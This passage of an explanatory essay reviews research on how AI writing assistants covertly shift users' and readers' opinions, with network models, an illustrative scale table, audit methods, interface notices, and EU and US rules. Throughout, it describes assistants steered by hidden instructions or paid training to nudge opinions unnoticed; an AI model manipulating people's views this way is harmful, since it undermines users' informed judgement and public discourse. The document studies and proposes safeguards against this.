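Jakesch and colleagues' second reason is that other people read what users write. Röttger and colleagues tested part of this by showing paragraphs to 7,996 new readers. On a 100-point scale, assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than human paragraphs did. Where the model had changed readers' impression of the writer only a little, assisted paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive than human ones. Assistance makes the text more persuasive whichever side the writer takes, so it would push a whole population one way only if the assisted texts leaned that way.

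Tsirtsis and colleagues, who did find such leans, built a mathematical model of how they could affect opinions across a network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, their new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion and the opinions they see in their contacts' posts, which an AI system has edited. In the model, the edits to a post influence only the people who read it, not the person who wrote it.

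In a simple version where everyone uses the AI system and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the average bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)).

Here *s* is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion, and *m* is how closely the edited opinion tracks the original, with 1 meaning that the edit adds no pull of its own. If *s* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, the network increases the bias to about 1.9 times its original size. If *s* is 0.6 and *m* is still 0.9, the network shrinks it to about 0.6 times its original size. So sharing amplifies the bias only when people are fairly easily moved by their contacts.

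The team then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using biases they had measured in a model's edits. When 60 per cent of users had their posts edited, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody has observed this amplification in people, and the simulation assumes that those users have every post on the topic edited and that readers take the edited opinion at face value. LinkedIn, whose post-editing button was one inspiration for the study, has since withdrawn the feature after more than two years.

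The third reason is a feedback loop. If assistants slant what people write, and developers train new models on that writing, the new models may be even more slanted. Jakesch and colleagues predict this but did not test it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite related work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) on cultural "lock-in", in which a model's output reinforces its existing tendencies over time. The loop is plausible for kinds of writing where machine text is already common, as in those peer reviews. But developers could break it through their choices about which text to train on and how to tune the model afterwards, and tuning can change a model's slant far faster than a few more slanted posts can.

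### An illustration of the possible scale

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. In 2023 the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good for society by 10 percentage points. Of its full-sentence suggestions, 86 per cent took the assigned side and 8 per cent were balanced, so at most 6 per cent took the opposite side. Its net lean, the share for the assigned side minus the share against, was therefore about 0.8. If the effect is proportional to the lean, a product with a net lean of 0.1 would shift its users by 10 × 0.1/0.8, or 1.25 points. If a fifth of the population used it to write on that topic, and nobody else was affected, opinion in the population would move by 0.25 points, or 125,000 people in a country with 50 million adults.

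The answer depends heavily on what else one assumes:

| Assumption | Shift among users (points) | Shift in the population (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One session, measured at once | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| One session, with 40 per cent of the shift left after a month | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A session every month, fading at that rate | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| A session every week, fading at that rate | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Three-quarters of users have this assistant, a quarter have one with the opposite lean | 0.6 | 0.1 |
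| Two assistants with opposite leans and equal numbers of users | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary lean has half the effect of a deliberate one | 5 | 1 |

The 40 per cent figure is borrowed from Hackenburg's conversations. The rows with repeated sessions show the level just after a session, once the total has settled, and rest on the generous assumption that the tenth session on a topic works as well as the first. The last row replaces the assumption of proportionality with the ratio that Shu and colleagues found between default and deliberately liberal summaries.

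Proportionality is only an assumption, since the 2023 experiment compared strongly one-sided assistants with no assistant and did not test a milder one. People might be less likely to notice and resist a mild lean, in which case a mildly biased assistant would shift opinion more than proportionally. Or its suggestions for the other side might bring up enough counterarguments to cancel the effect completely. The starting figure is also uncertain, because with groups of this size a difference of 10 points is compatible with a true effect of about 4 to 16. That range puts the shift among users in the first row between 0.5 and 2 points.

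Whether rival models offset each other depends partly on whether their biases differ, and the evidence is mixed. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, describes earlier research as finding that preferences vary by model and are inconsistent between languages, which would help biases cancel out. But the editing biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured were similar across model families. Even if two equally popular assistants had opposite biases, average national opinion would stay the same but their users would end up 2.5 points further apart.

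Most of the shifts in the table would also be very hard to detect with polls. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and opinion on most issues changes for many reasons at once. A drift of a quarter of a point could go on for years without any survey detecting it, and the same surveys could not rule it out.

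## Warnings, audits and rules for the opinions in writing assistants

Jakesch and his co-authors end their 2023 paper by asking developers to engineer the opinions in language models more carefully. They also want tools that monitor those opinions, both in the model and in the text it produces during use, because at the time they knew of tools for catching discriminatory or offensive text but of none for opinions. They call for a "broader democratic discourse" about which opinions a well-designed model should produce. They draft no specific law, but they hope further research will help legislators write rules against harmful latent persuasion.

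They also worry about how others will use the finding. Search engines and social networks already sell influence, and the operators of writing assistants may decide to do the same. The paper shows how easily a short hidden instruction can make a model favor one side of an issue, so publishing it might help someone do this. The team compares its dilemma to that of security researchers who disclose a software flaw. The comparison is a little generous, because a company usually wants to fix a flaw in its software, but one that learns its suggestions can change minds may try to profit from it. In a statement quoted by Scientific American in 2026, Naaman called bias "explicitly built into AI interactions" a "very plausible scenario".

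### The route to the Senate

In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a column on the research headed "Help! My Political Beliefs Were Altered by a Chatbot!". On his website, Jakesch writes that his insights "have been presented to the US Senate", and his Computational Social Science Lab makes the same claim. The person who presented them was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of a hearing on 16 May 2023, lists three witnesses, and Jakesch is not among them. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns could use models that predict public opinion to steer voters. Marcus replied that the risk was worse than that, because the systems might manipulate people directly, "maybe not even intentionally". He said he had put the column and a preprint of Jakesch's paper in the appendix to his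 remarks. (He described the paper as not yet peer reviewed, though Jakesch had presented it at a major conference the month before.)

Marcus concluded that the public needs to know what data companies train their models on. The next month, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, a set of written answers to senators, Marcus (2023) repeated that call and proposed audits of systems already in use. Jakesch's experiment supports audits much more strongly than disclosure of training data. Both of its assistants ran on the same GPT-3 model with the same training data and differed only in their hidden instruction, so no one could have learned from a complete list of that data which view their assistant was instructed to promote.

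### Notices and changes to the interface

Telling users about the bias is the easiest remedy, but in the 2026 experiments neither a warning nor a debriefing detectably reduced the shift in opinion. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not mention bias, and an accurate suggestion can still be the fourth in a row to favor the same side.

A more specific notice does change how people use an assistant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with an AI assistant. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust. Seeing the values reduced the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20 per cent. The texts also contained more unique wording, except when the chart compared the AI's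 values with the participant's own.

This is encouraging, but the study measured how much AI text people used, not whether their opinions changed. In the 2026 autocomplete experiments, even people who accepted no suggestions reportedly changed their opinions, so accepting fewer may offer little protection. The chart was also a poor guide to the assistant's suggestions, most of which Gao and colleagues found to be neutral towards the values displayed. The notice seems to have worked as a general prompt for people to write more of the text themselves, and an inaccurate one might have worked just as well.

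A notice could also appear during writing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. In a think-aloud study, participants used the display to monitor what they had reused and to decide when to paraphrase. The display might protect their style more than their opinions, since paraphrasing a borrowed argument can lower the similarity score without changing the argument.

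A notice about opinions would be more useful if it showed which side the suggestions favour, for instance that most of them on this topic oppose the death penalty. The software could not reliably determine this from one session, because five suggestions from a mildly biased assistant will often favour the other side by chance. The notice would have to draw on a much larger test of the assistant.

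Another option is to have people write down their own position before the assistant offers anything. As Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports, Naaman does this himself, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". This approach also fits the finding by Bhat and colleagues that writers often start weighing suggestions before they have finished working out their own ideas.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, tested a demanding version of this. They randomly assigned 900 people to three ways of writing a policy essay and analysed the results of 659. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then record at least one disagreement with the AI. Another was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and the third had no AI. Everyone wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes later. Raters who did not know which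 group each writer was in scored the reasoning of people who had adopted the AI's text 0.38 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who had never had AI (d = 0.28). Those who had started with their own position did not score below the group without AI. They had also done more work, so the order of the steps may not explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues measured reasoning, so we don't yet know whether the same routine protects opinions. It may, because people tend to stick to an answer they have stated, which is why Jakesch's team didn't ask for opinions before the 2023 task. But participants in the second 2026 experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier and still changed them, so a stated opinion would probably have to be recent to offer protection. Stating an opinion first might also make people resist good arguments along with bad ones.

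Any such step takes time, which is a problem for a product people use to save time. In a 2023 experiment that Jakesch ran with Fu, Newman and Kreps, 120 people answered emails as if they worked for a legislator. Those who received whole drafts worked faster and were more satisfied than those who received sentence suggestions, but had a weaker sense of agency. A company that makes its users think first may lose some of them to competitors.

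### How an opinion audit works

An opinion audit is a systematic test of which views a model expresses, on which topics and how often. For an autocomplete tool, it might go as follows:

1. Choose the topics and write openings that users might plausibly type, some undecided and some already arguing for a side.
2. Run each opening through the actual product many times, with whatever hidden instructions the operator has added.
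3. Have people or another model label each continuation as for, against, balanced or neither.
4. Subtract the share against from the share in favour to get the net lean on each topic.
5. Repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions.

The repetition matters because a mild lean is hard to detect. An auditor would need about 800 continuations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a net lean of 0.1 from an even split by the usual statistical standard. A computer can easily generate that many, but most users will see far fewer on one topic.

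An audit's result can depend on the openings it gives the assistant to continue. When Jakesch and colleagues checked their own assistant, in effect a small audit, it took the assigned side much less often when completing a participant's sentence than when suggesting a whole one. An audit that used only blank pages would have overstated how often the assistant took that side in mid-sentence. Labels are also uncertain. People who labelled the same sentence in that study agreed 84 per cent of the time.

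Many early audits tested models with opinion polls rather than writing tasks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers to survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed from those groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The gap remained even when a model was asked to answer as a member of a particular group.

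Polls let researchers compare a model's answers with people's, but people don't use a writing assistant by offering it four options, and a model that must pick one may give an answer it would rarely produce otherwise. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models' answers to a popular political quiz changed when the models were no longer forced to choose, and also changed with small differences in wording. Gao's team built its chart of GPT-4o's "values" by asking the model questions from the World Values Survey, but those values mostly did not show up in the suggestions. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise found only a moderate correlation between the opinions models stated and the way they edited posts.

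Later audits therefore use writing requests. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues took 212 political issues and about 3,900 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They combined each template with every issue in neutral, positive and negative framings to make 2.49 million prompts. The models often leaned towards one side of an issue, and their leanings were similar. Where the team could compare the models with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

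The companies also test their own models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. OpenAI checked for answers that state political opinions as the model's own, cover one side more fully, inflame or dismiss the user's view, or refuse without good reason. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show political bias. Most people are not asking about politics, though, so that figure is a poor measure of bias in the responses where it could matter.

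Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests for help with opposite sides of an issue and checked whether the model helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness. The method suits autocomplete, since an auditor can start one sentence for a policy and another against it. But a tool could finish both equally well and still favour one side when the writer has not taken a position, which is when latent persuasion can probably influence the writer most. An audit therefore also needs neutral openings, as in *IssueBench*.

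### What would a neutral autocomplete suggest?

An audit can measure which way a writing assistant's suggestions lean, but someone still has to decide what the lean should be. The usual proposals for neutrality are balance, refusal, matching public opinion and letting users choose among models with declared leanings. These apply differently to an autocomplete tool than to a chatbot, because the tool can show only one continuation at a time.

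A chatbot can set out both sides in one answer, but autocomplete can be balanced only over many suggestions, and one writer sees few of them. Even if each suggestion were equally likely to favour either side, 37.5 per cent of people who saw five would get at least four on the same side. The tool could alternate between sides, but it would then sometimes suggest the opposing view in the middle of a writer's argument. For writers who have already chosen a side, helping each side equally well is a better standard than suggesting both sides equally often.

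Avoiding contested topics is more practical for autocomplete than for chatbots. A person who asks a chatbot about abortion and is refused gets no answer, whereas a person whose autocomplete suggestions stop appearing just keeps typing. Bhat and colleagues note that most autocomplete products already claim to avoid overtly political content. But it is hard to decide which topics to avoid. A list of controversial subjects might well have left out social media, and the suggestions in the 2023 experiment still changed people's opinions of it.

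Matching public opinion gives the majority extra help, even though it sounds democratic. An assistant that copied the balance of opinion in the 2023 control group's posts would have a net lean of 0.1 against social media, and would expose undecided people to that lean. The developer would also have to choose which public to match, which is awkward for a product that people use in a hundred countries.

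If users choose among models with declared leanings, a one-sided suggestion is no longer a problem in itself, because they know which way the model leans. They will probably choose models that agree with them. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) found that participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Such a market would make it harder for one company to move everybody's opinions in the same direction, but it would also confirm people in what they already think. Many people would never choose, and would use whatever assistant came with their phone or their employer's software.

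For autocomplete, the most workable combination seems to be offering no suggestions on the most contested topics and helping writers who have taken a side equally, whichever side it is. This doesn't remove the leanings in suggestions on other topics, so audits have to cover more than party politics.

Some technical measures avoid the question of which opinion is right by using the writer's own opinion as the standard. In a study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues piloted two ways to stop AI help from making writers seem more extreme. One added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance has this effect and that most writers dislike it, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. The other used a model trained to predict how readers would perceive a new paragraph. The writer's own opinion offers less guidance as a standard when the writer hasn't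 formed one yet.

### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

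The Act's ban almost certainly does not cover accidental latent persuasion, which would have difficulty meeting nearly all of its conditions. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. The ban on subliminal techniques does not contain that word, but an assistant's suggestions are visible, even if users miss the pattern and its effect on them. The Act's preamble leaves some room for argument, because it says that a provider need not intend the harm and mentions techniques people cannot resist even when they are aware of them. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. The co-writing experiments measured survey answers, and a shift of half a point on a five-point scale is far from a harmful decision. An assistant with secret instructions to favour one side before a referendum would be a stronger case, though a regulator would still have to show the harm.

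The EU's Digital Services Act may fit better. It requires very large online platforms, including X and LinkedIn, to assess and reduce foreseeable negative effects of their services on civic discourse and elections. That duty does not depend on intent, so it could plausibly cover a feature that rewrites or explains users' posts, though it would not cover a word processor.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on it that December. Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rules again leave out accidental leans, and they apply only to what the government buys.

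The order's transparency requirement is more useful than the order's title suggests. Vendors can meet it by disclosing a model's hidden instructions or its evaluations. Such disclosure would have immediately exposed the bias in Jakesch's assistants, as it did with the guideline that biased Grok's explanations of abortion posts. Finding bias that comes from training would still require an audit.

Advertising has made the worry about selling influence more immediate. At the 2023 hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "we don't have an ad-based business model". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The company promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and away from topics such as health and politics, and not let them influence what ChatGPT says, according to letters that the Office of Senator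 Markey (2026) released that month. Anthropic, which received a similar letter, said in February that Claude would stay free of advertising.

A labelled advertisement below an answer is overt persuasion, and users can discount it. Senator Edward Markey also asked both companies whether they had made or planned agreements for advertisers to pay them to train a model more heavily on the advertisers' material, so that it favours their products without any visible advertisement. Such agreements would let advertisers buy latent persuasion. They would be easier to regulate than political slant, because the payment involves a contract, and a rule can require companies to disclose it without anyone having to define a neutral opinion.

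### Who should hold the power

The strongest objection to regulating the opinions in models is that it gives governments power over speech. Officials would have to decide what counts as slanted, and they have their own opinions and electoral interests. The American order illustrates the risk because it demands neutrality while singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A later administration could keep the rule and name a different ideology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a state cannot interfere with private speech in order to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It is unsettled how far that protects a machine's suggestions. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley raised a different fear, that companies would end up controlling the new agency meant to oversee them.

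The usual reply is that companies already exercise this power in private. Their staff choose the training data, write the hidden instructions and decide which suggestions count as good. As Marcus told the senators, "Those who choose the data will make the rules". These people are also not representative of the public. When Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 Americans, the practitioners rated values for responsible AI as less important overall and emphasised different ones.

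The reply is right that leaving models alone is not neutral, but it does not follow that a government would do better. Users who dislike one company's slant can switch to a rival, unless a government has imposed the same slant on every company. But competition is a weak check when users cannot see the slant and the rivals share it.

Disclosure rules avoid much of this conflict. A law could require companies to publish hidden instructions that bear on public questions, report paid influence and let independent researchers audit the suggestions people receive, without dictating what any model writes. Altman told the senators that independent audits were "very important". Even these rules would put some pressure on speech, because companies would tune their models to whichever test the newspapers reported. Several competing audits, with published methods, would make it harder for any one definition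 of neutrality to become official.
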